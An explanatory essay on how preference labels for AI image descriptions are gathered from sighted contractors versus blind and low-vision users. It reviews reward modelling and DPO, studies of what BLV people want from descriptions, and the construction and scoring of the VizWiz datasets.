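# Sighted proxies and blind users as sources of preference labels for image descriptions

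## Preference labels and the people who give them

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people have no sight, or limited sight that glasses do not correct. They often learn what a picture shows from written image descriptions, many of which AI models now write. Developers train and score these models partly on preference labels, which are recorded judgments that one output is better than another, or ratings of a single output's quality. Sighted people give most of these labels.

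In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a blind person photographs a can from the kitchen cupboard and asks an app what it is. The app's model produces two descriptions. One reads "Canned pears in juice. The bottom of the label is out of frame." The other reads "A can of sliced peaches stands on a wooden counter in soft daylight, next to a blue mug." Later, a sighted contractor at a data-labelling company compares both descriptions with the photo, sees pears on the label and picks the first. That choice goes into the training data and slightly changes how the model describes cans for later users.

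Here the contractor could check the descriptions against the photo, which the user could not do. Such checks matter. In *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025), one blind respondent described an AI tool that mistook canned pears for canned peaches, in a household with a severe peach allergy. If both texts had said pears and differed only in length, word order and the mention of the mug, the contractor could still have picked one, but the photo would not have settled the choice, and the contractor would have been guessing what helps a person listening in a kitchen. The paper's title comes from another respondent, who blamed the tools' failings on models "trained by non-disabled people".

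### How images arrive as text

A screen reader is a program that turns the contents of a screen into speech or braille. For an image on a web page, it uses the alt text, a description that the page's author adds in the HTML. The *Images Tutorial* from W3C, the web's main standards body, tells authors to fit the wording to the image's purpose. For example, the exact type of a bird may matter much more on a website about birds than on one about parks. A purely decorative image gets an empty alt attribute so that screen readers skip it.

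A sighted reader can glance at a paragraph and find the product name in the middle of it, but a listener hears the words in order and has to wait for the name or skip ahead without knowing what they missed. Screen reader users typically get around this on a long page by jumping from heading to heading, but a description of a can has no headings.

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people have different needs for descriptions of photos they take themselves than for descriptions of pictures on the web, most of which sighted people took. Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues (2024) treat the two separately in *Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications*, and give examples of what people ask about their surroundings, such as whether a protein bar contains soy or which blouse has the pink flowers. A photo with such a question is called a visual question. Early services passed visual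 questions to sighted people. VizWiz, a research app, sent them to crowd workers and volunteers, and Be My Eyes has connected users with sighted volunteers since 2015.

In 2023 the same company added an AI model. Be My Eyes' *Announcing ‘Be My AI’* (2023) explains that the user takes a picture, receives a detailed description and can then ask further questions in a chat. Users can still call a volunteer to check the result, and deafblind users can read the replies on a braille display. One of the announcement's examples is getting the cooking directions from a popcorn box. Be My Eyes' help page *Be My AI Image to text assistance* adds that users can send more pictures from other angles.

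A "better" description is harder to define in these conversations because the user can ask follow-up questions. If a description leaves out the cooking time, the user can get it with one more question, but if it gives the wrong time, the user has no particular reason to ask again. A label on the first reply alone doesn't cover what happens afterwards.

In the *Screen Reader User Survey #11 Results* (2026) from WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, about 60% of 1,780 respondents said they commonly use AI to generate image descriptions or alt text. This figure is rough because the sample was uncontrolled and about 5% of those who answered use a screen reader for reasons other than disability.

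### From photo to label

A labelling task starts with an image and sometimes a question, which leave out much of the user's situation. A contractor shown a photo of a can does not know that the user has an allergy unless the user typed it in. For web images, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) note in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility* that crowdsourcing projects mostly show workers the image on its own, without the article or post it came from.

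The team then gathers candidate texts, which it may sample from one model or collect from several. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that teams prefer texts from the model they are training, or a closely related one, because models phrase things differently. He also stresses that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the one it was compared with. If neither description of the can names the variety of fruit, one of them still becomes the "chosen" text.

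Contracted professional workforces provide most of the preference labels for the best-known language models, according to Lambert. Some products also collect judgments from their own users, through a thumbs-up button or by asking them to choose between two replies. A blind user who gives this feedback is judging text meant for them, while a contractor is a proxy rater, someone who judges outputs meant for other people. Many teams skip human raters and have a language model compare the texts, which costs far less. Whose judgment the labels reflect then depends on the judging model's prompt and training data.

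Human raters work from instructions that the buyer and the data company agree on, which can cover many corner cases and priorities. For image descriptions, the instructions might tell raters to favour a text that names the product first, or one that states that the label is unreadable. Good instructions can make a sighted rater's choices reflect some of what blind users want, but how much is uncertain. Lambert lists as an open question in the field whether professional raters follow the preferences they are given or fall back on their own.

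An annotator either rates one text, say from 1 to 5, or compares two on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A comparison scale with an even number of points rules out ties. Lambert reports that early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale and then reduced each answer to a binary signal for training.

That reduction costs more here than it might for chatbot replies. A rater who strongly prefers "pears" because the other text names the wrong fruit, and a rater who slightly prefers a text because it leaves out the mug, both end up contributing one pair with one winner. (Some training methods keep the strength of the preference as a margin, which helps if the rater's sense of strength tracks the harm to the user.)

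When several raters see the same item, the team combines their answers, usually by an average or a majority vote. Teams usually assume that disagreement is noise around a shared opinion. If the raters disagree because they have different needs, the average may not describe what any of them prefers.

### Metrics, reward models and DPO

Researchers use some labels only to check automatic scores. A reference-based metric measures how closely a new description matches texts that people wrote for the same image. A reference-free metric uses only the image and the description, or the description alone. Researchers test both kinds of metric by comparing their scores with human ratings. High agreement with sighted raters does not show that a metric also agrees with blind users.

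Other labels train a reward model, which predicts human ratings or choices. The usual version rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the input (the photo and any question), $A$ and $B$ for the two texts, and $r(x,A)$ for the score that the reward model gives to $A$. The probability that a rater prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

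where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the scores counts. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. If 70% of raters prefer $A$ to $B$, the best-fitting lead for $A$ is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

In a second stage of training, the description model writes descriptions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the description model to get higher scores, with a penalty if it differs too much from its original version.

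Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets to the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it for language models, and it carries over to models that also take images. It works with two copies of the model: a frozen reference copy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a copy in training $\pi$. For any text $y$, let $s(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which measures how far training has raised that text's log-probability above the frozen copy's. For a pair with chosen text $y_c$ and rejected text $y_r$, training minimises

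$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c) - s(y_r)]\big).$$

DPO makes the chosen text more probable relative to the rejected text, using the frozen copy of the model as the baseline. Pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly produce the largest changes. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly DPO keeps the model close to its starting point.

A modest majority among raters can produce a very lopsided model. Suppose many raters judge one pair and 70% choose $A$. At the exact optimum, training multiplies the odds of $A$ against $B$ by $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$, which is about 4,800 when $\beta = 0.1$. If a different pool split 45 to 55, training would instead multiply the odds of $B$ against $A$ by about seven. These figures overstate the effect, because real training stops well short of the optimum and most pairs have only a few labels. The direction is still right, and the text that a small majority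 of the pool prefers can become nearly the only text that users get. Rafailov and colleagues show that training through a reward model has the same optimum, given the same settings.

Neither formula has a term for who the rater was, so a contractor's choice and a blind user's choice count the same unless the team adds weights or fits separate models.

### How the rater's position differs from the user's

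Unlike a blind user, the sighted contractor can see the photo, which helps in judging whether a description is accurate. But seeing the photo may make it harder to judge whether the description is useful. A person looking at the can fills in whatever the text leaves out, and may not notice how little "a can of fruit" tells someone who has only those words.

Researchers can remove sighted raters' advantage by using a no-image condition, in which raters judge a text without seeing the image. Kreiss and colleagues had sighted participants read a Wikipedia article and a description, answer questions about the description's quality, and then see the picture and reconsider their answers. Before seeing the picture, a rater can judge how likely the description seems to be true. But if it describes a can of pears, the rater can't tell whether the can actually holds peaches, because both are about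 equally plausible.

Hiding the picture from a sighted contractor leaves other differences between the contractor and a blind user. The user photographed the can for a reason, such as making dessert, avoiding an allergen or sorting the cupboard, while the contractor is working through a queue of unrelated items. One respondent to the survey by Garg and colleagues wanted the colour name of a lipstick but got every other detail on the packaging. A rater who didn't need the colour name could easily have marked that description as thorough.

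The contractor also reads the text on a screen and probably has little or no experience with screen readers. A sighted reader can skip an opening such as "The image shows" with almost no effort, but a listener hears it every time. Sighted raters could get somewhat closer to the user's position by listening to the texts through a screen reader, but they would still lack the habits of people who listen this way every day, many of them at high speed.

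It is harder to say which group judges errors better, because each can catch some that the other cannot. The contractor can compare the text with the photo, provided the photo is legible and the contractor looks closely. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 100 mg medicine dose described as 200 mg. A hurried rater could miss that, and both numbers sound reasonable to someone who cannot read the label. Users can catch some errors from what they know about their own lives. One respondent in the survey by Garg and colleagues rejected a medicine name because they had never taken that medicine. Users may find other mistakes by touch or smell, by taking a second photo or by calling a volunteer. Some errors come out only later, as when somebody mentioned that a lotion had left a white cast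 on the user's skin.

### Two kinds of proxy judgment

A contractor asked "Which description is better?" may make either of two judgments. In an own-preference judgment, the rater reports what they find useful. In a judgment on behalf of others, the rater estimates what another group would find useful. These judgments could produce opposite labels for the same pair of descriptions. For example, the contractor might enjoy a line about soft daylight in a photo of fruit but guess that a blind user would want the fruit described first.

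Health research has dealt with this problem for longer, because relatives and carers often fill in questionnaires for patients who cannot. *Informal carers’ perception on perspective taking when reporting as proxies* describes a "proxy-person" perspective, in which carers answer as they believe the patient would, and a "proxy-proxy" perspective, in which they give their own view. *Developing a proxy version of the Adult social care outcome toolkit (ASCOT)* credits the distinction to Pickard and Knight. Its questionnaire asks for both answers separately, so carers can give their own opinion without presenting it as the patient's. *Proxy reporting in health*, a review of the instructions that carers receive, includes studies that asked for both views, studies that asked only for the patient's, and one that did not specify a perspective.

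Studies of image descriptions also mix raters' own preferences with their estimates of other people's. In some studies, sighted people choose the text they like. In others, they are told that the text is for someone who cannot see the image, which invites them to estimate that person's preference, but are then asked for an overall rating without being told whose opinion it should express. Recruiting blind raters does not remove this ambiguity. A blind rater who judges a description of a stranger's can is also a proxy, because the rater has the relevant listening experience but does not share the stranger's allergy or dinner plans. That rater may answer from personal taste or try to speak for blind people in general. The stored label usually records which text was chosen but not whose preference the rater was trying to express.

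## What blind and low-vision people want from image descriptions

A sighted contractor who compares two descriptions of a can has to guess what the listener needs. Researchers have instead asked blind and low-vision people what they want, mostly through long interviews and diaries. The answers depend heavily on where people come across an image and what they are trying to do.

### Seven kinds of source

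Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020), in *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, interviewed 28 blind and low-vision people for 75 minutes to two hours each. Participants also opened several websites or apps on their phones, told the interviewer what they learned about the images there, and explained what they would have wanted instead. The title comes from one participant's complaint about Facebook's automatic descriptions, which at the time listed the things in a photo without relating them to each other.

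| Where the image appears | What participants wanted to know |
| --- | --- |
| News | Why this picture goes with the story, who is in it, what they are doing, how they look |
| Social networks | Who is there, their expressions, what they are doing, why someone posted it |
| Shopping | Colour, cut, material, fit, logos, any scratches or dents |
| Employers' websites | Whether staff look happy, how they dress, what the workplace is like |
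| Dating | Hair, build, clothes, tattoos, the setting of the photo |
| Documents and slides | Whether the image matters at all, and if so the content that the text relies on |
| E-publications | Mostly the same as for documents |

For images from all seven sources, participants wanted to know about any text, the people present and the names of objects. They wanted other details for far fewer sources, mentioning tattoos only for dating sites and damage only for shopping.

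The answers about dating sites and e-publications are weaker than the others. None of the 28 participants had used a dating site, so they had to imagine what they would want there. The questions about e-publications always came last, and the researchers suspect that participants were tired by then. The researchers also wanted to find the range of wants rather than how common each one was, so they listed an item even if only one participant asked for it.

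The interviews also asked participants to rate 13 statements on a scale, but Stangl and colleagues decided not to report the scores, since one person might choose the middle of the scale out of indifference and another because the question seemed ethically complicated. Ratings in a preference dataset can be ambiguous in the same way, and the team usually has no interview transcripts to check.

### The same image in five scenarios

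In the 2020 interviews, the type of image varied with the source. Shopping sites mostly show single products on plain backgrounds, so people unsurprisingly wanted product details there. In *Going Beyond One-Size-Fits-All Image Descriptions*, Stangl, Verma and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of source and image by asking 28 BLV people about the same images in different scenarios. Each scenario combined a source with an information goal, which is what the person wants to find out.

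The researchers used five images and five scenarios: learning about working conditions from a news site, buying a gift online, finding out what a friend is doing on social media, planning a trip on a travel site, and sharing a photo of one's own. Every participant answered for all 25 combinations, which gave 700 responses. Stangl and colleagues sorted the content as follows:

- Wanted in every scenario: people's names or identities, their gender and style of clothing, the type of location and the name of the place, the scenery, the climate, the look and feel of the surroundings, what is happening, and what food is present.
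- Wanted only in some scenarios: height, body posture, hair colour, profession, race or diversity, and building style.

They propose the first list as the content of a "minimum viable description", which a writer or model could extend once the scenario is known. The list probably depends on which scenarios the researchers picked. In the 2020 interviews, people's clothing came up for only three of the seven sources.

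Participants also asked for details that a photo cannot show directly, such as how the food tasted or what the photographer intended. A sighted rater who checks each sentence against the picture would probably mark these details as unsupported, even though a blind listener had asked for them.

One of the images showed a bazaar. As Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel (2024), in *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility*, recount, participants wanted to know about the bazaar itself in the news scenario, but about the shirts on sale there in the shopping scenario. For travel, participants in general asked for geography and landscape. Three invented descriptions of such a photo show how far apart these wants are:

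- News: "Three traders work behind crowded stalls in a covered market. One is folding shirts and another is serving a customer. There are no chairs."
- Shopping: "Loose short-sleeved shirts in white, red and dark blue hang from a market stall. The collars have embroidered edges."
- Travel: "A covered bazaar with a high stone roof. The lane between the stalls leads to a sunny square with a hill behind it."

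All three could be true of one photo. A contractor who sees only the photo has no good way to choose between them, so the choice depends on which reader the contractor happens to imagine. Training on that choice would favour the same kind of description for similar photos, whether they appear in a news article or a shop.

### Descriptions that use the web page

A model can avoid some of this guessing by reading the page around the image. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel built a browser extension that does this with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. It collects the page's title, address and text, and any existing alt text. It then scores each piece of text by its position relative to the image and how well it matches the image's content. GPT-4V picks out the words that refer to something visible and writes a description from those words and the image.

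On a furniture page, the ordinary "context-free" description covered the whole room, including the curtains, rug and lamps. The context-aware description focused on the sofa and used the page's word "chenille" for the fabric, which the context-free one had described as velvet-like.

Twelve BLV people who already used AI description tools compared the two versions for six images. They first browsed each page for up to two minutes, then rated both descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which, and chose one. They preferred the context-aware version 76% of the time. Its average rating was higher for overall quality (4.13 against 3.48), for how easily people could imagine the scene (4.08 against 3.33), for relevance (4.09 against 3.79) and for plausibility (3.75 against 3.27). Each participant then brought two images of their own and compared labelled versions. They preferred the context-aware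 description for 16 of these 24 images and the context-free one for five.

This fits what people said in the interviews, though better selection of detail may not explain all of the preference. GPT-4V usually declined to identify people from a photo alone, while the extension could take their names from the page, so some of the preference may come from hearing a name like "Billie Eilish" instead of "a woman".

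Participants found the context-aware descriptions more plausible, even though two researchers who checked the sentences of both versions found a similar share of them accurate. One participant explained that he trusted the context-aware text more because it repeated details from the page. Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel warn that mistakes drawn from the page could be harder to doubt for the same reason.

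The two researchers also found a similar share of relevant sentences in both versions, but the BLV participants rated the context-aware version as more relevant. The researchers coded single sentences and the participants rated whole descriptions, so the different methods could explain the gap as much as the different judges.

Participants did not all agree, even when the page and the goal were fixed. Ten of the 12 preferred the description that focused on the sofa. The other two liked hearing about the room, and one said it helped him judge how the sofa would go with other furniture.

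### Questions about people's own surroundings

A photo that a BLV person takes at home has no web page around it, so researchers have used diaries to record what people wanted. Gonzalez and colleagues had 16 BLV people spend two weeks using an app whose captioning model predates current chat models. People often wanted to identify an object, check one of its features or understand the scene around them. Less predictably, they also used the app to avoid touching something disgusting or dangerous, to check whether anyone else was there, and to settle disputes with other BLV people about how something looked. Average satisfaction was 2.76 out of 5.

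Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues ran a similar diary study with 20 people in late 2024, using GPT-4o, and average satisfaction was 4.13. The two studies had different participants, but the size of the rise suggests that the better model helped a lot.

In the later study, the most common goal was to identify something, accounting for about 21% of use when each participant counts equally. Reading text, numbers or graphics made up 14%, and checking a visual feature, such as whether pomegranates looked ripe, made up 9%. Participants gave no goal for another 22%. General descriptions of scenery, which make up many image-captioning datasets, accounted for only about 4%.

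Participants asked follow-up questions in 68% of entries. This rate is probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers limited the first description to one sentence, partly to encourage questions. The questions still show what the first description left out. Of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photo, 156 were requests for text, 121 were about what something was, and 104 were requests to confirm something, such as whether there were two men in a photo. A plain yes or no can answer this last kind of question better than a rich description.

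Satisfaction was high even though about 22% of the answerable questions got a reply that was at least partly false. Low scores often came from cases where the user could notice the error. GPT-4o is now an old model, so that error rate is mainly of historical interest, but what people want to know probably changes more slowly.

One participant, a sculptor, photographed his clay pieces to learn how a sighted person would interpret them. He asked, for instance, whether a piece looked "functional" or "realistic". A sighted rater's own impression is close to what the user wants from a question like that, but it is less useful to someone who wants a medicine label read aloud.

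### Video and movement

With video, people also care about when a description comes. For *It's Kind of Context Dependent* (2024), Jiang, Jung and colleagues surveyed 85 blind and low-vision people and interviewed 15 of them about audio description, the spoken narration of what happens on screen. People wanted details of the actions and equipment in how-to videos, but cared more about the people, their clothes and the setting in short videos they watched to keep up with friends. One survey respondent avoided audio description for concerts because the narrator talks over the songs.

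*Describe Now* (2024) reports on a system that lets viewers request a description at any moment. Six participants preferred ready-made narration for entertainment, where they wanted to stay immersed. Nine found on-request descriptions useful for videos they had to follow actively, such as cooking, exercise and educational ones.

Live descriptions of real surroundings also have to keep pace with the user. The system in *WorldScribe* (2024) gives basic descriptions, sometimes just the names of objects, while the user turns quickly to scan a room. Hoogsteen et al. (2022) studied what people need to know while moving by having 13 cane users walk through city streets and ask the experimenter for the information they needed. The researchers' reason for being selective was that people can take in only so much while walking.

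More recent prototypes have drawn similar requests. In *SceneScout* (2025), ten blind participants used AI descriptions of street-level images to explore places before going there. Some appreciated hearing about small hazards such as tree roots and cracks in the pavement. One disliked the phrase "landscaped area" and needed to know whether it meant grass, dirt or a park. Another wanted to know about parking because their partner drives. Participants in *RAVEN* (2025), which tested an AI assistant in virtual 3D scenes, valued detail but found some descriptions too wordy. One suggested describing only nearby objects or letting users set the amount of detail.

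Guiding people as they moved seems to have been harder for the models of that period. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite exploratory studies in which live assistants built on GPT-4o handled simple questions about a still scene but failed when users wanted spatial guidance. A preference label for one frame and one description would miss much of this problem, because "door on your left" can be correct for the frame but reach the person after they have walked past the door.

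### Differences among BLV people

People who describe scenes to BLV callers over live video adapt to each caller. *Conversations for Vision* (2018), an interview study of these remote assistants, lists what they need to know about a caller: how severe the visual impairment is, when it began, what experience the person has, and, for topics like science, how much the person knows about the subject. Contractors who label image descriptions usually have none of this information about the people the descriptions are for.

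Age at onset matters because someone who once saw well can draw on visual memories. In the 2020 interviews by Stangl and colleagues, a woman who lost most of her sight at 32 wanted as many details as possible in almost every situation, because they helped her "paint the picture". An 18-year-old woman blind from birth wanted much less, and did not need to hear about a bird flying over the people in a news photo. Onset may not explain this difference, because the second woman said she had loved detail when she was younger but no longer had time for it.

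Some evidence also suggests that these differences are manageable. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Chmiel and Mazur, who compared audio description preferences across levels of vision and ages at onset of vision loss, and concluded that "middle-of-the-road" solutions could serve most users. That work was about video narration and may not apply to a question about a medicine bottle.

People with low vision are less well represented in this research than the term BLV suggests. They made up seven of the 28 participants in the 2020 interviews and seven of the 20 in the GPT-4o diary study. In the study of context-aware descriptions, all 12 participants were totally blind or had only light perception. In the video study, 45 of the 85 survey respondents had low vision, but all 15 interviewees identified as blind. Someone who can see the shape and colour of a package may want a description to give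 only the small print, and these studies give little idea of how common that preference is.

Readers' expertise affects which words are useful to them. One participant in Gubbi Mohanbabu and Pavel's study worked in the car industry and much preferred a description that named the models and their grilles. Another did not know the terms in a detailed description of a dress, though he thought a regular dress buyer would like it. Two others did not know what a Grammy trophy looks like and would have liked the description to mention its gramophone shape as well as its name. A sighted rater looking at the photo could easily miss the need to describe the shape.

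People also differ in how much information they want and how much work they want to do to get it. In the GPT-4o diary study, the sculptor started a conversation in 46 of his 49 entries. A Paralympic athlete did so in six of 26, and compared getting information out of the app to "pulling teeth". She preferred apps that told her more at the start. Some participants in the 2020 interviews wanted everything a sighted person would get, as a matter of fairness, while others found too much information distracting or boring.

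### What interviews can establish

Interviews are a good way to discover kinds of need. Suppose one BLV person in ten has a certain need and will mention it when asked. A random group of 28 then has about a 95% chance of including at least one such person. If only one in a hundred has the need, the chance falls to about 25%. Researchers recruited the real samples largely through mailing lists, social media and organisations for blind people, not at random, so they may have missed more needs than these percentages suggest.

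It is much harder to estimate an error rate for sighted labels from these studies, because they did not ask sighted people the same questions. Jiang and colleagues discarded the answers of 16 sighted people who had filled in their survey. Many of the things BLV participants wanted would occur to a sighted person too. Anyone buying a shirt wants to know its colour and sleeve length, and a sighted contractor who knew that the sofa photo came from a furniture shop might well have picked the same description as most of the BLV participants. In that case, the main problem with the label would be that the contractor had not seen the web page, which is much easier to fix than the choice of rater.

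Interviews also let people ask for everything at once, whereas a rater often has to choose between a description that gives the colour and one that gives the material. We can't learn from a list of wants which of the two a blind shopper would give up. To find out how often sighted raters would choose differently from blind raters, researchers have to show both groups the same descriptions with the same context and count the disagreements.

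## Who asked, who answered and who judged in the VizWiz data

VizWiz was the first public dataset of photos taken and questions asked by blind people. Sighted people wrote the answers and captions and decided which questions could be answered. A model can therefore score well on blind people's questions just by agreeing with sighted people about the answers.

### From phone app to dataset

*From Image to Language* (Ishmam, Shovon and colleagues, 2023), a survey of visual question answering, traces the VizWiz app to work by Bigham and colleagues in 2010. A user took a photo and recorded a spoken question, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, sent back an answer. The app came out in May 2011. Over four years, 11,045 people used it to ask 72,205 questions, according to *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018), the paper that turned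 the questions into a dataset.

Users had agreed to share 48,169 of these questions anonymously. To hide who was asking, Gurari and colleagues had crowd workers transcribe the recordings, and re-saved the photos to strip out hidden data such as the location. They then removed 14,796 questions. About half of these had fewer than two words. Crowd workers and then the researchers themselves flagged the other 7,319, mostly because the photo might reveal who or where somebody was. (This should leave 33,373 questions, but the paper gives the final number as 31,173 and does not explain the difference.)

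The privacy filter was necessary because people had sent these photos to get help, not to publish them. But it also made the dataset less typical of what people ask. It removed photos showing faces, financial statements, prescriptions and addressed letters, and a wrong answer about a prescription can do far more harm than a wrong answer about a shirt. Gurari and colleagues suggest that researchers could create such questions artificially. A few similar questions did get through, including the paper's examples "What type of pills are these?" and "Who is this mail for?", although the crowd workers decided that neither photo allowed an answer.

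The remaining questions still sound like people talking to someone. The most common is "What is this?", and the median question is five words long. Some recordings started late or ran on, which produced questions like "oven set to thanks?". One person asked which of two bags would be appropriate for a gift. Gurari and colleagues compared their dataset with 14 earlier ones, in which crowd workers, recruited participants or computer programs had made up the questions, so nobody needed the answers.

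### Where each part came from

People who used the app could get answers from crowd workers, an image-recognition service, Facebook, Twitter or email. The dataset instead uses ten new answers per question, which Gurari and colleagues collected from Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. The workers saw the photo and the transcribed question. The instructions told them that the photos came from blind people and asked for "a brief phrase and not a complete sentence". Workers could also reply "Unsuitable Image" if the photo was too poor, or "Unanswerable" if it did not contain the answer.

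| Part of the data | Who supplied it |
| --- | --- |
| Photo | Blind users of the app |
| Spoken question | The same users |
| Written question | Crowd workers, who transcribed the recording |
| Ten answers | Crowd workers, who could see the photo |
| Answerability label | The same crowd workers, through their answers |
| Caption | Crowd workers |
| Whether an answer helped the person who asked | Nobody |

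The captions belong to a later dataset, VizWiz-Captions, introduced in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, which Gurari (2026) dates to August 2020 in a CV from June 2026. The photos again came from blind people and the captions from crowd workers. A caption is even further from the user's need than an answer, because it does not respond to a particular question. A worker who captions a photo of a milk carton may not mention the sell-by date, even if the person took the photo only to learn that date.

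It makes sense to ask sighted people what a photo shows, and ten of them will usually get it right. Deciding how much to tell the user does not require sight in the same way, and the workers had little say in it because the researchers had asked for a brief phrase. The short answers therefore mostly reflect the instructions and are weak evidence of what even sighted people consider a good reply. Gurari and colleagues wrote openly that the answers "should represent common sense from sighted people".

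### How the accuracy score works

The usual score for VizWiz answers comes from VQA, a 2015 dataset for which crowd workers wrote both the questions and the answers. For a model's answer $a$, it is

$$\text{accuracy}(a) = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of the ten answers that match } a}{3},\ 1\right).$$

An answer gets full marks if at least three workers gave it, two thirds of a mark if two did, and one third if one did. This allows for some disagreement, since "blue" and "navy" can both get credit for the same shirt. But the answer has to match the workers' wording, which works tolerably for answers of one or two words and badly for longer ones.

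One VizWiz user photographed a tube of lip balm and asked "What is this?". The most common crowd answer was "blistex", the brand. Suppose, since only the most common answer is known here, that six workers wrote "blistex", two wrote "lip balm", one wrote "chapstick" and one wrote "unanswerable". Some possible replies would then score as follows:

| Reply | Matching answers | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
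| "blistex" | 6 | 1 |
| "lip balm" | 2 | 0.67 |
| "unanswerable" | 1 | 0.33 |
| "This is a tube of Blistex lip balm." | 0 | 0 |
| "toothpaste" | 0 | 0 |

The full sentence gives both the brand and the type of product but scores the same as "toothpaste". Refusing to answer would have scored higher. A developer can avoid these zeros by telling the model to reply in a word or two, but then the test no longer measures the kind of reply that an app like Be My AI gives its users.

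Crowd workers did not get full marks either, averaging 0.75 when Gurari and colleagues scored each worker's answer against the other nine. For about 12% of the questions, no three workers gave the same answer, so no answer could have earned full marks.

The best model in the 2018 paper scored 0.475 after training on VizWiz, while similar models trained only on VQA scored about 0.14. Much of that gain came from learning when to answer "unanswerable". The best model scored 0.776 on questions where that was the expected answer, which made up about 35% of the data, but only 0.294 on the large group of questions that needed something other than a number, a yes or a no. When each type of question is weighted by its frequency, the unanswerable questions account for more than half of the model's total score. These models are long obsolete, but the calculation shows how heavily the score depends on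 the answerability labels.

### Longer answers from experienced describers

Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, collected new answers to the same photos and questions without the length limit. Their dataset, VizWiz-LF, has 600 questions, 150 from each of four types: identifying an object, describing it, reading text, and everything else. They kept blurry and dark photos, including those the crowd had labelled unanswerable.

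The researchers hired 20 people with experience describing images for blind and low-vision people, paid them about $28 an hour on average, and asked for detailed answers. Each question got one expert answer. Six AI models from that period also answered every question, bringing the total to 4,200 answers.

| Source | Average length in words |
| --- | --- |
| Original crowd answers | 1.7 |
| BLIP-2 | 12.3 |
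| Gemini | 16.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 18.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.0 |
| LLaVA | 27.0 |
| Expert describers | 41.2 |
| GPT-4V | 73.2 |

The expert answers are about 24 times as long as the crowd answers. Huh and colleagues take this as a sign that the short answers were insufficient, but length alone cannot show that, because the crowd workers were told to be brief while the experts were encouraged to be thorough. The experts also spent nearly four minutes on each question, compared with about 36 seconds for the crowd workers.

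Where the crowd had marked a question as answerable, 53% of the expert answers added something the user had not directly asked for, and 35% explained how the describer had reached the answer. For example, an answer to a question about a T-shirt's colour could also include the wording of its logo. Somebody choosing clothes might be glad to hear this, or might have to wait through it to learn the colour. At an ordinary speaking rate of 160 words a minute, 41 words take about 15 seconds and GPT-4V's 73 take about 27.

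Better evidence comes from a small survey in which eight BLV people compared the crowd's short answers with the experts' long ones. They ranked the long answer higher 75% of the time. They also gave the long answers better average ratings on a scale from 1 to 3:

| | Short answers | Long answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | 2.18 | 2.60 |
| Helpfulness | 1.93 | 2.65 |
| Plausibility | 2.38 | 2.68 |
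| Clarity | 1.92 | 2.70 |

Participants ranked shorter answers higher only when the question was about one specific attribute, such as the colour of a T-shirt. This fits the diary studies, in which people often wanted a quick confirmation. Neither length is therefore a safe default for training. If a dataset always labelled the longer answer as better, a model trained on it would learn to describe a shirt's surroundings to someone who asked only about its colour.

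The survey had only eight participants, a very small sample, and the long and short answers differed in more than length. Skilled describers took their time over the long answers, while hurried workers wrote the short ones. A cleaner test would ask the same describer for a short and a long answer to each question. The participants were also proxy raters, because they judged answers to other people's questions. I still expect the general preference to hold, since the short answers' average helpfulness rating of below 2 is poor, but the 75% figure could easily change with different participants or a different mix of questions.

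The same paper also reports a larger rating experiment with 20 BLV and 20 sighted people. Some of the BLV participants learned what the photos showed from crowd-written VizWiz descriptions.

### Disagreement over which questions have answers

Gurari and colleagues counted a VizWiz question as unanswerable if at least half of its ten crowd answers were "unanswerable" or "unsuitable image", which was true of about 29% of questions. The VizWiz-LF sample has 600 questions, of which 230 (38%) were unanswerable according to the crowd's majority answers.

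The experts often disagreed with the crowd. They answered 99 of the 230 questions that the crowd had marked as unanswerable, and declined to answer 61 of the 370 that it had marked as answerable.

| | Expert answered | Expert declined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd: answerable | 309 | 61 |
| Crowd: unanswerable | 99 | 131 |

The two groups therefore agreed on 440 of the 600 questions, or about 73%. The paper's text gives 52%, but its results table gives 0.73 and its other figures for the experts also fit these counts, so the 52% is probably a mistake. Even 73% is not very high, since marking every question as answerable would have matched the crowd's label 62% of the time.

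Experts disagreed with the crowd more often on questions the crowd had labelled unanswerable, answering 43% of those but declining only 16% of the others. Huh and colleagues explain that a few crowd workers had often answered the questions labelled unanswerable, but the majority vote discarded their answers. One user asked for the names of all the spices in a cabinet. Several workers replied "unanswerable", presumably because some of the labels were hidden, while others listed celery salt, oregano and whatever else they could read. The expert did the same in more detail and mentioned that there were more spices without a visible label. That answer would be more useful to someone looking for the oregano than the official "unanswerable" label.

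Another user asked "what is this?" about a bottle. Of the seven crowd answers printed in the paper, three were "unsuitable", two were "lotion", and the others were "Bottle" and "hand holding product". The resulting label was unanswerable. The expert told the user that it was a pink Avon bottle with some of its text in French. Voting on exact wording favors "unsuitable" here, because people who give up all write the same thing, while people who try to answer split their vote among different words.

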